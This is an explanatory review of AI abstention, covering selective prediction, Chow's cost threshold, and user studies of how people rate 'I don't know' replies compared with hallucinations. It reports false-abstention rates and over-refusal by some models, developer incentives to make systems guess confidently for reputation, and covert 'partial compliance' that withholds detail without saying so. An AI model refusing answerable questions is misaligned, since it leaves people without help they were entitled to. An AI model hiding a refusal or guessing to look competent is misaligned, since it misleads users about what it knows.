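# When AI says "I don't know": why people override abstentions and how to make them usable

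## What abstention is and what people can do with it

In artificial intelligence, abstention means that a system gives no answer because it is likely to be wrong or lacks evidence. For example, a medical classifier may return no diagnosis for an unusual patient, and a chatbot may reply "I don't know". Abstention is meant to prevent confident errors, including hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. But the person still has no answer, and the value of the abstention depends on what they do next.

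Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, interviewed 20 users of a research assistant that answers policy questions from a library of World Bank reports and replies "I don't know" when the reports cannot support an answer. One user did not want "no answer" to be an option at all and said that after enough such replies, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Another described switching to Perplexity, which searches the open web, when the library fell short. Switching can make sense, because a web search may find a good source that the library lacks. But it may also find a wrong answer stated confidently, after the user has left the one tool that flagged the difficulty.

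### Abstention and its neighbours

Researchers often use "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and includes refusals on grounds of harm. It is better to treat those separately as safety refusals, in which the system declines a request because answering could cause harm, whether or not it could answer correctly.

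Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety can look identical on the screen, and they overlap inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 matched sets of prompts, each with a question about something fictional or unsupported, a similar question about a real but sensitive target, and a harmless, answerable counterpart to each. In six small open models, the internal shift from answering to declining pointed in much the same direction for both kinds of refusal (a cosine similarity of about 0.70 to 0.79 where the match was closest, with 1 meaning identical). Each kind also had a smaller component of its own, which stood out most in the later layers. Training a model to be less quick with one kind of refusal may therefore affect the other as well.

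What a user misses out on depends on why the AI doesn't answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants to judge replies to requests that a chatbot could have fulfilled, such as one for classic jokes. Participants preferred full compliance whether the scenario gave them a benign or a malicious motive. The chatbot in that study withheld a satisfactory answer, but an AI that abstains because it doesn't know may have only a guess to offer. Preferring full answers to refusals doesn't show whether the same person would prefer a guess to no answer. Studies of safety refusals are therefore only partial evidence about abstention. Their findings on wording probably carry over better, since people can find a reply curt whatever the reason for it.

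The term a study uses is a poor guide to which kind of non-answer it examined. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls its non-answers "refusals", but they were abstentions, because the reasons shown to participants were insufficient or conflicting information.

### How a system abstains

Engineers usually build abstention as selective prediction, in which a model shows its output only when an estimate of reliability passes a threshold. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) cites work by Chow from 1957 as an early source of the idea. For each case *x*, a predictor *f* produces an answer *f(x)* and a selection function *g* returns 1 or 0. The system outputs *f(x)* when *g(x)* = 1 and abstains when *g(x)* = 0. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its average error on those cases. *SelectiveNet* (2019) explains that designers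 can trade one against the other. A stricter threshold normally brings fewer errors but also fewer answers, so a selective system's accuracy means little without its coverage.

In this set-up, the system has a best guess even when it abstains, so designers must choose what to do with it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, notes that the withheld prediction can be kept as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to handle. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) say that medical software could likewise still display its output, because abstaining is meant to signal that a human should look at the case.

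An abstention that passes the case to a named person or process is a deferral. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to 1990s software that monitored power plants for anomalies, normally without human involvement, and passed uncertain cases to the operators.

Systems that act, such as agents that book flights or change records, need a slightly different test. *AgentAbstain* (2026) scores an agent as abstaining if it asks which patient, order or flight the user means before it takes a consequential step. An agent that picks one without asking, or that acts and then adds a warning, has not abstained. An error message from the underlying service does not count either, because the agent did not decide to abstain.

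A false abstention is one on a case that the system would have answered correctly. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an explicit option to abstain. When the correct answer was listed, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the rate by only about five percentage points on average, so most abstentions had little to do with whether a correct answer was available. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the correct option was present. That is looser than the definition above, because it may include questions the model would have answered incorrectly. ChatGPT Astra, which abstained most often, was also the most accurate of the eight when it did answer.

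### A worked example

Suppose a system is asked 100 questions. It answers 80, getting 72 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 20. If it had answered those 20, it would have got 12 of them right and 8 wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to abstain | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Forced to answer everything | 84 | 16 | 0 |

Coverage is 80%, and accuracy on the answered questions is 90%, compared with 84% when the system must answer everything. Abstaining halves the number of wrong answers but also withholds 12 right ones per 100 questions, which are the false abstentions. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, and this can be calculated with a simple formula once someone has assigned a number to the harm of each.

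The example also shows why overriding can seem worthwhile. A person who forces a guess on all 20 questions gets 12 right answers (60%) and 8 wrong ones, but can't tell which are which. Sending the questions to a human reviewer produces more right answers only if the reviewer gets at least 13 right, and the review takes time.

Real systems vary widely in how many right answers they lose for each error avoided. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained versions of a small language model on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. A right answer earned one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer a penalty that differed between versions. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained, and it got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A one-point penalty cut wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered right answers only slightly, to 87.6%. With a ten-point penalty, wrong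 answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and right answers dropped to about 63%. That version lost roughly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided, compared with one and a half in the example of 100 questions.

### What a person can do with an abstention

Someone who receives an abstention has six broad options:

- decide alone, on their own knowledge;
- use the fallback, meaning whatever the designers have arranged for the case after an abstention, such as human review, a further test or a search;
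- drop the question;
- press the system for a guess;
- switch to another tool;
- have the feature disabled, or its threshold lowered.

Pressing for a guess, switching tools, and disabling or loosening the feature are overrides, because each sets the abstention aside. Deciding alone is not an override and is often what the designer wanted. Kompa and colleagues describe abstention in medicine as a way to have the expert look at the patient again or to prompt further laboratory tests. Dropping the question can also be reasonable. One user interviewed by Karnatak and colleagues called "I don't know" half of the answer, since it pointed to a gap in the research.

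Some behaviour is hard to classify. Another of those users rephrased queries systematically until results came. Rephrasing counts as following a fallback if the new wording adds a missing year or region, because the assistant itself suggests ways to reformulate. Repeating the same question until something comes out is pressing for a guess. Nobody can tell the two apart from a usage log that shows only a second query. Switching tools is also ambiguous, because it counts as following a fallback if the designer has arranged a handoff to the other tool.

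Overrides also differ in how many cases they affect. Pressing the system for a guess affects one case, while lowering the threshold changes every later case, perhaps for colleagues who never complained. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an abstention policy, the rule that determines when the system withholds advice, from an abstention regime, which is what users experience, including the explanation they receive when advice is withheld. People who ask to have abstention removed are usually reacting to the regime, and a better explanation or fallback might satisfy them without a change to the policy.

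### The claim to test, and what would count as evidence

A common worry about abstaining systems is that people override or switch off those that abstain often, and that people act on fluent wrong answers. Acting on such answers is a form of over-reliance, which means following a wrong AI output when one could have done better without it.

This worry has two parts, that people abandon tools that abstain and that they believe fluent errors, and each needs its own evidence. People who switch to tools that answer more readily but check the answers mainly lose time, and abstention protects people who believe fluent errors but put up with abstentions. The worry is most serious if both parts hold, since someone could then leave a system because it withheld a doubtful answer, get the same answer elsewhere, and act on it.

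Until recently, leading chatbots rarely abstained, so people had few abstentions to override. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 frontier models on mathematics, medical and science questions and found that they typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when told that the penalty for a wrong answer was up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The 63% abstention rate that Wilcox and colleagues recorded, on a different kind of test, shows that a product that abstains often now exists.

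Researchers have studied people's reactions through four measures that are easy to confuse.

Satisfaction is how a person feels about a reply. Nahar and colleagues had 599 participants each rate 18 replies on a five-point scale. The replies were written in advance, so participants couldn't rephrase a question or insist on an answer. A low score therefore indicates displeasure, but not what the participant would have done about it.

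Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates it from reliance, which is observable behaviour, and argues that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI when they should. The paper's search returned 729 results, but only 22 studies measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices as participants.

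Trust ratings alone can hide a large difference in how well people perform with two systems. In an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, participants sorted short phrases by whether each described a laptop or a jacket, with help from a simulated system. On the ambiguous phrases, people whose system abstained got 69% right, while people whose system made wrong suggestions got 42% right. The two groups rated their systems about equally trustworthy, at 5.72 and 5.88 out of 7.

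Advice-taking is whether people follow the advice a system gives. Wolczynski and colleagues measure it in a series of personal finance decisions, comparing an AI that sometimes withholds advice with one that always offers it. Because advice-taking is a behaviour, it is more relevant here than a rating, but ignoring advice is not the same as overriding an abstention.

Actual bypassing means asking again for a guess, opening another tool, or getting the feature changed. It is the most direct evidence of whether people override abstentions, but few studies record it. Most experiments provide one system and a fixed set of tasks, so participants have no other tool to turn to. Evidence of bypassing therefore has to come mainly from systems in use, through interviews about what people remember doing and logs of some of what they did. Karnatak and colleagues recommend that developers track reformulated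 queries, abandoned sessions and returning users alongside the abstention rate. These logs would still miss searches that users run in another window.

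## When overriding an abstention is reasonable

Whether it is sensible to press a system for a guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and what would be lost without an answer. Engineers have long had a rule for weighing these factors, and the person who receives an abstention can use it too.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* describes the best rule for when a pattern-recognition machine, such as a reader of printed pages, should reject a pattern and send it for a rescan or manual inspection. The machine should reject whenever the probability that its best guess is correct falls below a threshold. That threshold depends on the values assigned to an error, a rejection and a correct recognition.

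Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and going without an answer costs *a*. If the best guess has probability *p* of being right, the threshold follows in three steps:

1. Answering gains 1 with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected value is *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which equals *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*.
2. Abstaining has a value of −*a*.
3. Answering is better when *p*(1 + *c*) − *c* > −*a*, which rearranges to *p* > (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*).

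Chow puts the limit on the probability of error instead, but the two forms are equivalent.

In the 100-question example, the system abstained on 20 questions, and forced guesses would have been right on 60% of them. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good (*c* = 4), guessing on all 20 gives 12 right answers, which add 12, and 8 wrong ones, which subtract 32, for a total of −20. Whether that is worse than having no answers depends on *a*.

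| Cost of no answer (*a*) | Threshold for answering | Value of 20 guesses | Value of 20 abstentions | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −20 | 0 | Accept the abstentions |
| 1 | 60% | −20 | −20 | No difference |
| 2 | 40% | −20 | −40 | Press for the guesses |

A person in the last row is right to override, even though 8 of the 20 guesses will be wrong.

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to state their confidence in answers to factual questions, many of them obscure. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was about 10 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and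 about 45 for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Anyone who applied the formula to Llama's stated confidence would often choose wrongly.

### What the fallback is worth

The loss *a* from abstaining depends mostly on what happens next. Suppose the question goes to a reviewer who is right with probability *q*, and waiting causes a loss of *d*. If we replace −*a* in the formula with the reviewer's expected result, the system's guess is better when *p* > *q* − *d*/(1 + *c*). If the review were free and instant, the person should use whichever source is more often right. Waiting lowers the accuracy the guess needs, but only a little when errors are very harmful. With *c* = 4 and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, a guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth taking only if the loss from waiting exceeds the value of a right answer.

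Reviewers may also perform differently after an AI abstains than they would with no AI at all. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients who had acute respiratory failure. On the conditions where the AI was usually wrong, clinicians were 66% accurate alone, 56% when they saw its predictions, and 64% when they instead saw a notice that it was deferring to them. The AI was right only about 10% of the time on those conditions, so withholding its predictions was clearly better than showing them. But clinicians who saw the notice missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians with no AI input. If missing an illness is worse than treating one that isn't there, the abstention did more harm than the drop from 66% to 64% suggests.

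### Designers and users face different costs

Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a legal complaint. A friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer. A corporate lawyer who answers may break professional rules by advising outside their field. Going without an answer would hurt the injured person equally either way, but the lawyer has more to lose than the friend from giving a wrong answer.

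A company that offers a legal chatbot is in a similar position to the lawyer. Suppose it fears lawsuits over wrong answers and loses nothing when a user leaves without an answer, so that *c* = 9 and *a* = 0. Its threshold is then 90%. A user with no other source of advice might have *c* = 4 and *a* = 2, and so a threshold of 40%. Under the same rule, the company should withhold any guess that is between 40% and 90% likely to be right, and the user should press for it.

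An app's threshold can also be lower than the user's. An app that loses subscribers when it abstains, and is rarely harmed by its errors, might have *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.8, which gives a threshold of 10%. A user with *c* = 4 and *a* = 1 has a threshold of 60%, so the app will give that user many answers they would be better off without.

Sometimes a wrong guess mainly harms a third party. A clerk who forces a guess to clear a backlog saves time, but an applicant suffers if the guess is wrong. The override can be rational for the clerk and still do more harm than good, because the clerk's *c* doesn't include the harm to the applicant.

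One remedy would be to let users tell the system how bad a wrong answer or an abstention would be for them. Zong and colleagues tried a version of this by stating scores in the prompt: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Under these scores, the model should answer only when it is at least 70% confident. Stating them, along with a request for the model's confidence and a short set of principles about honesty, made GPT-5 mini's abstentions better targeted than telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. But the model did not adjust its threshold as the scores implied. It responded far more to changes in the reward for abstaining than to changes in the penalty for errors, although a penalty of 100 should have pushed its threshold above 99%. A user who tells a chatbot that mistakes would be very harmful therefore can't assume that it will become cautious enough.

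### Why people misjudge the costs

People immediately notice the delay from an abstention but not the error it prevented, because they never see the wrong answer. Chow described the same imbalance for operators of recognition machines. They could easily count rejections, but detecting errors was extremely costly and slow because it usually required human inspection.

Missing feedback also makes forced guesses look better than they are. If a person presses for all 20 guesses in the example and later discovers only half of the 8 errors, they will believe that 16 guesses, or 80%, were right. With *c* = 4 and *a* = 1, that is above the 60% threshold, so they will conclude that overriding is worthwhile when it actually makes no difference. If nobody checks the answers, every guess will seem right.

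The cost of an error is also easy to underestimate when it arrives late or falls on someone else. With *a* = 1, a person who estimates *c* at 2 when it is 4 will use a threshold of 33% instead of 60%. People can overestimate or underestimate *a*. Someone in a hurry may exaggerate a short wait, while a designer who never waits for the reviewer may set *a* to zero.

Chow's paper offers a partial remedy, which is to estimate errors from the rejections alone. Suppose raising the threshold from 80% to 81% makes a machine reject ten more cases. Each had about a 20% chance of being wrong, so the change averted about two errors. Adding up such steps gives the total number of errors averted, without anyone having to check an answer. An organisation could show users that total next to the hours they spent waiting, though the total would be wrong if the machine's probabilities were wrong.

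### How false abstentions weaken the signal

An abstention is a useful warning only if the system's guesses on the questions it declines are much less reliable than the answers it gives freely. False abstentions reduce that difference. They also withhold correct answers, which users may be able to get from another tool.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured in *HalluLens* how often 13 models, all since superseded, declined to answer short questions generated from Wikipedia pages. The rates ranged from 1% for Mistral Nemo to 83% for Llama-3.1-8B. They assumed the facts were in the training data and counted every non-answer as a false refusal, so these figures may overstate false abstention.

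Some users could have gained by switching from Llama-3.1-405B to GPT-4o, two of the larger models. Per 100 questions, Llama-3.1-405B gave about 32 right answers and 12 wrong ones and declined 57, while GPT-4o gave about 53 right and 43 wrong and declined 4. With *c* = 4, GPT-4o was the better choice only if the penalty for going without an answer was above about 2. With *c* = 1, a penalty of just over 0.2 was enough. Many people could therefore reasonably have switched for casual questions, even though GPT-4o made nearly four times as many errors.

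Wilcox and colleagues found in their Arctic science tests that abstention rates still vary widely among current models, but overall rates don't show whether a particular abstention is worth heeding. Judging that requires knowing how often a guess would have been right on the questions the model declined to answer. Zong and colleagues measured this by asking for a best guess after every abstention. When they told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and withheld about 53% of the answers it would have got right. Their figures imply that about 36% of its forced guesses were right, compared with 78% of the answers it gave freely. With the fuller prompt that announced payoffs, it answered 56% of the questions and only about 20% of its forced guesses were right, so its abstentions were rarer and more informative. Llama-3-8B, given the simple instruction,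 abstained on 99.8% of the questions, so its abstentions gave almost no information about any particular question.

In other systems, an abstention can be a strong or a weak sign that the model would answer wrongly. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model answering from retrieved documents, got 54% of its freely given answers right but only 11% of its forced ones. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the mathematics problems that their cautious models skipped to the version that almost never abstains. It solved 34% of the problems skipped by the model trained with a one-point penalty for errors, and 75% of those skipped by the model trained with a ten-point penalty.

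The table shows how high *a* must be before pressing for a guess makes sense in each case, again with *c* = 4. For the mathematics models, the guess comes from the version that almost never abstains.

| System that abstained | Guesses that would be right | Press for a guess if *a* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with retrieved documents | 11% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, payoffs announced | 20% | 3.0 |
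| Mathematics model, one-point penalty | 34% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to say "I don't know" | 36% | 2.2 |
| Mathematics model, ten-point penalty | 75% | 0.2 |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't rank the systems. All five could show the user the same message, "I don't know." Someone who has learned from a system like the last one that this message usually hides a good answer would make a serious mistake by overriding the first system's abstentions too.

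### Why experts avoid saying "I don't know"

So far we have treated a system's willingness to abstain as a matter of its threshold. Human experts also worry about how admitting ignorance will make them look, and developers have similar worries about their products. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018; published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2020) models this problem as a game between an expert and a decision maker.

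The decision maker asks an expert a question that has two possible answers but may be unanswerable. A good expert learns the answer if there is one and otherwise realises that the question is unanswerable, while a bad expert learns neither the answer nor whether one exists. In the simplest version, experts care only about their reputation, which is the probability the decision maker assigns to their being good.

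A good expert who faces an unanswerable question would like to say so, but a bad expert can say the same thing. Whether experts stay honest depends on what the decision maker can check afterwards. Suppose that half of experts are good, a quarter of questions are answerable, and the two answers are equally likely. If every expert is honest, "I don't know" comes from all the bad experts and three quarters of the good ones, so anyone who says it has a reputation, or probability of being good, of about 43%. The table compares this with the reputation one expert could expect from guessing instead.

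| What the decision maker checks | Expected reputation from "I don't know" | Expected reputation from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 100% |
| Whether the answer was right | 43% | At least 50% |
| Whether the question was answerable (bad expert) | 37.5% | 25% |
| Whether the question was answerable (good expert, unanswerable question) | 50% | 0% |

If nobody checks an expert's answer, people can't tell a guess from knowledge. Checking whether the answer is right is not enough in this case, because a guess is right half the time and a lucky guesser looks competent. Nor does this check distinguish a good expert facing an unanswerable question from a bad expert, since both are equally likely to guess right.

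Checking whether the question was answerable changes experts' incentives. An expert who confidently answers an unanswerable question is exposed as bad, because a good one would have known it was unanswerable. This gives good experts, and in this example bad ones too, a reason to admit ignorance. If half the questions were answerable, bad experts would gain by sometimes guessing, but good ones would still be honest. Backus and Little present such checks as a new way to get uninformed experts to say "I don't know".

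The model fits AI products in some ways. Users often can't tell whether a system abstained because it is weak or because the question is hard, and many never check the answers they get. They also seem to give systems little credit for caution. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated answers from a system that sometimes declined no more accurate than answers from one that never did. A developer that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to make its system guess, and benchmarks that reward guessing strengthen that incentive.

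Evaluators can also check whether a model makes up answers by asking it about things that don't exist. Bang and colleagues ask models about an invented animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and an invented Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse, so they know that any confident description is made up.

Other assumptions in the model fit AI less well. A good expert in the model always recognises an unanswerable question, but most of the systems that Wilcox and colleagues tested barely changed their behaviour when the correct option was missing. Experts in the model also either know the answer or know nothing about it, so an uninformed expert's guess adds no information. But an AI's withheld guess may be right 36% or 75% of the time, and a user with a high enough *a* can reasonably want it.

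The AI system also has no career to protect, but its developer's concern for reputation affects the system through training and the choice of threshold. A decision maker may see a human expert answer only a handful of questions, but an evaluator can ask an AI system thousands and require a guess after every abstention, as Zong and colleagues did. Publishing the results would give users an estimate of *p*, which an abstention alone does not provide.

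## Experiments on how people rate an AI that declines to answer

Chow's rule shows when a person would be better off with a guess than with no answer, but it doesn't predict how they will feel about either. Researchers have measured these reactions in several experiments by asking people to rate replies. Nahar and colleagues made the most direct comparison by showing the same participants correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions.

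### Doubtful answers scored higher than no answer

Nahar and colleagues took 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions. The 36 included what happens if you swallow gum, whether tap water is safe to drink, and whether American lawyers may lie for their clients. For each question, an AI model wrote a correct answer and then a believable hallucination that changed an important detail. The correct answer about lawyers was that strict ethical rules forbid lying, while the hallucination was that they may exaggerate details if it helps the case. Every abstention was a version of "I'm unable to answer that question."

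Each participant saw 18 replies. Participants in one group saw no abstentions, those in two groups saw two, and those in the other two groups saw four. One of the two groups at each number of abstentions also saw a reason for each one, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Half of the remaining replies were correct answers and half were hallucinations. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

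| Group | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People rated unexplained abstentions barely above the minimum. In every group that received abstentions, ratings differed more between hallucinations and abstentions than between correct answers and hallucinations.

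Participants rated the accuracy of hallucinations lower than that of correct answers, at about 3.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction reflects more than perceived accuracy and may also depend on the value people place on a definite answer. But 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so the typical hallucination seemed doubtful to participants rather than plainly false. People were therefore happier with a doubtful answer than with none, which is less surprising than preferring an answer they knew to be wrong. The averages don't show how people felt about the hallucinations they had spotted. Participants may also have been more sceptical than ordinary users, because the instructions said the study was about judging the accuracy of AI text.

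The choice of questions may have lowered the ratings for abstentions. People probably expect a chatbot to know whether tap water is safe, so "I'm unable to answer that question" looks like a malfunction. They might be more forgiving of an abstention when the question is obviously hard, but Nahar and colleagues left out obscure topics.

Their averages imply that even abstentions that replaced only hallucinations would lower a system's score. The system that never abstained gave 9 correct answers and 9 hallucinations, and its average satisfaction was 3.38. If unexplained abstentions had replaced four of the hallucinations, the average would have fallen to about 2.99. A developer who used ratings like these, or votes in public model comparisons, to choose between the two versions could pick the one that hallucinates more.

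### Judging the whole system

After the 18 replies, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the AI on 12 qualities, such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and say whether they intended to use it in future. The average of these ratings did not differ reliably between the five groups. The system that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher on the five-point scale than the average of the four that did, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. Abstaining at these frequencies may therefore lower ratings slightly, but is unlikely to lower them much. People can evidently be very dissatisfied with a particular abstention without thinking less of the system.

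The exception was people with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning they want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured this need by asking participants how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Among people one standard deviation above average, the system that never abstained scored 3.64 overall, while the four that abstained scored between 3.08 and 3.30. Among people one standard deviation below average, the abstaining systems scored slightly higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

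People with a high need for closure rated individual abstentions no more harshly than others did. At every level of the trait, definite answers scored about 1.9 points higher than abstentions. But people with a high need for closure were worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 among people with a low need for closure. So the participants who most favoured the system that always answered were also somewhat less able to spot its errors. That combination would make overriding abstentions most dangerous, though the difference is modest and nobody in the experiment had a chance to override anything.

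Papenmeier and colleagues also found that abstaining did not damage a system's reputation, even when it abstained on a third of the cases. Their 108 participants sorted 30 phrases about laptops and jackets, 10 of which were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". The simulated system always labeled the 20 clear phrases correctly. On the ambiguous ones, it gave one group the right label, another group no label and a third group the wrong label.

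| On ambiguous phrases, the system | Participants' accuracy | Perceived performance (of 7) | Competence (of 7) | Trustworthiness (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right label | 76% | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Abstained | 69% | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Gave the wrong label | 42% | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

None of the differences in ratings was statistically reliable. The 27-point drop in accuracy with wrong labels was reliable, but the seven-point difference in accuracy between the first two groups was not.

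These accuracy figures give a rough idea of when abstaining is worthwhile. If people are 76% accurate with right suggestions and 42% accurate with wrong ones, then their accuracy with suggestions that are right with probability *p* is 42 + 34*p* per cent. That exceeds 69% only when *p* is above about 79%. This assumes that people would treat a mixture of right and wrong suggestions as these groups treated theirs, which the experiment didn't test. The threshold is high partly because people did fairly well on these phrases without a suggestion.

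The ratings are limited evidence that people accept abstention, because participants may have been unable to judge how good their system was. A system that gave the wrong label on a third of the phrases scored about as well as one that was always right. Many participants were also unaware of the system's influence, and 56% of the group with wrong suggestions said that the suggestions had not affected their choices. The equal ratings do suggest that a system can abstain openly without looking incompetent, but with about 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust.

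The two experiments also differed in how an abstention affected the participant. In the one by Papenmeier and colleagues, the software only assisted people, who could still read the phrase and decide for themselves when they received no suggestion. In the one by Nahar and colleagues, an abstention meant that the participant's only source of information provided none. People may tolerate abstention more easily from an assistant than from a source they are relying on for the answer.

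### No extra credit for the answers given

Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes admitted that it didn't know, and they did not think it was more confident in those answers.

But in this experiment, participants were right not to give the AI extra credit for abstaining. In every group, half of the definite answers were hallucinations (9 of 18, 8 of 16 or 7 of 14). The abstentions replaced correct answers and hallucinations equally, so they didn't make the remaining answers more reliable. A system that abstained mainly where it would have been wrong would deserve more credit.

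We don't yet know whether users of such a system would notice. They would probably need to find out which answers were right, but Nahar and colleagues waited until participants had given all their ratings to reveal that some replies were false. With feedback along the way, people might learn to trust a system that abstains well, or to ignore the abstentions of one that abstains badly.

### Explanations help, at least when abstentions are rare

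When only two of 18 replies were abstentions, giving a short reason for them clearly raised satisfaction with them, from 1.23 to 1.91. With four abstentions, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with only two abstentions, both explained, average satisfaction across all 18 replies was lower than in the group with no abstentions (3.21 versus 3.38), a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

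Nahar and colleagues infer that explanations can't make up for abstaining too often. Repetition could also explain the result. The experiment used only two stock explanations, so participants who received two abstentions saw each explanation once, while those who received four saw each one twice. A reason may seem less genuine the second time it appears word for word. Reasons specific to each question, such as which document was missing, might stay more convincing, but the experiment didn't include any.

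The scale also limits what the experiment can show about frequency. Unexplained abstentions scored 1.23 when they were rare and 1.24 when they were frequent, but the lowest possible score was 1, so ratings had almost no room to fall if people minded the fourth abstention more than the second. The "frequent" rate was also only 22%, so the experiment doesn't show how people would rate a system that declines more often than it answers, as ChatGPT Astra did on the Arctic questions.

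Explanations improved people's opinion of abstention in general. At the end, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about abstentions, such as that they are frustrating or a sign of failure. Those who had seen explanations were less negative by about a third of a point out of 5, and there was no sign that this benefit depended on how often the system had abstained. But the explanations did not improve participants' overall evaluation of the system or reliably make the AI seem more confident.

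Participants viewed abstention more favourably in principle than when they rated actual abstentions. They were neutral on average (3.03 out of 5) about whether they would rather get some answer from an AI than none. They apparently agreed (4.12) that it is more ethical for an AI to decline than to risk giving false information. The paper lists the second item as reverse-coded and does not make clear whether 4.12 is the score before or after the reversal, but agreement is the more plausible reading. If that reading is correct, people can approve of a policy of abstaining and still dislike its results in their own case.

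### What the wording can offer

Other experiments have varied the wording more widely, though much of this evidence comes from safety refusals. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial: a brief one with no reason, a factual one, one that diverted the user to something else, and one that expressed an opinion. One of its two studies covered requests that the model couldn't fulfil for technical reasons. This is closer to abstention, though a technical limit isn't always a lack of knowledge. The other study covered requests that policy restrictions ruled out, which is closer to safety refusals.

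Participants found the brief denials the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. These findings support offering a next step as well as a reason.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues covered only safety refusals. They compared full compliance with a direct refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a related safer topic, and what they call partial compliance. In partial compliance, the chatbot gives general information but leaves out the details the user would need to act on it, and does not say that it is refusing. Each participant rated eight replies on seven-point scales.

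| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Giving a reason raised transparency ratings by about 1.5 points but satisfaction ratings by only 0.8. People understood better why the AI had declined, but they still didn't get what they had asked for. Redirection did no better than giving a reason, which makes the appeal of diverting replies in the study by Wester and colleagues less certain.

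Partial compliance was easily the most popular of the four alternatives to a full answer, but copying it for abstention would be risky. The version that Zheng and colleagues tested is deliberately vague and looks cooperative. A system that replied this way when it didn't know the answer would hide that from the user, who might not realise they needed to look elsewhere. An honest version would give whatever the evidence supports and state what is missing. For example, a research assistant could report a country's school enrolment in 2020 and say that it has no figure for 2024. People might like this nearly as much as partial compliance, but none of these experiments tested it.

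Expectations may matter as much as wording. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, the best predictor of satisfaction was how well the reply matched what the participant had expected the chatbot to share. But participants rated the match and their satisfaction at the same time, so a disappointed person may have marked both down. Papenmeier and colleagues told people in the abstaining group in advance that the software did not reach a decision on some phrases. That warning may help explain why this group rated the system no lower than others did. An experiment could test this by giving the warning to only half of the users of an abstaining system.

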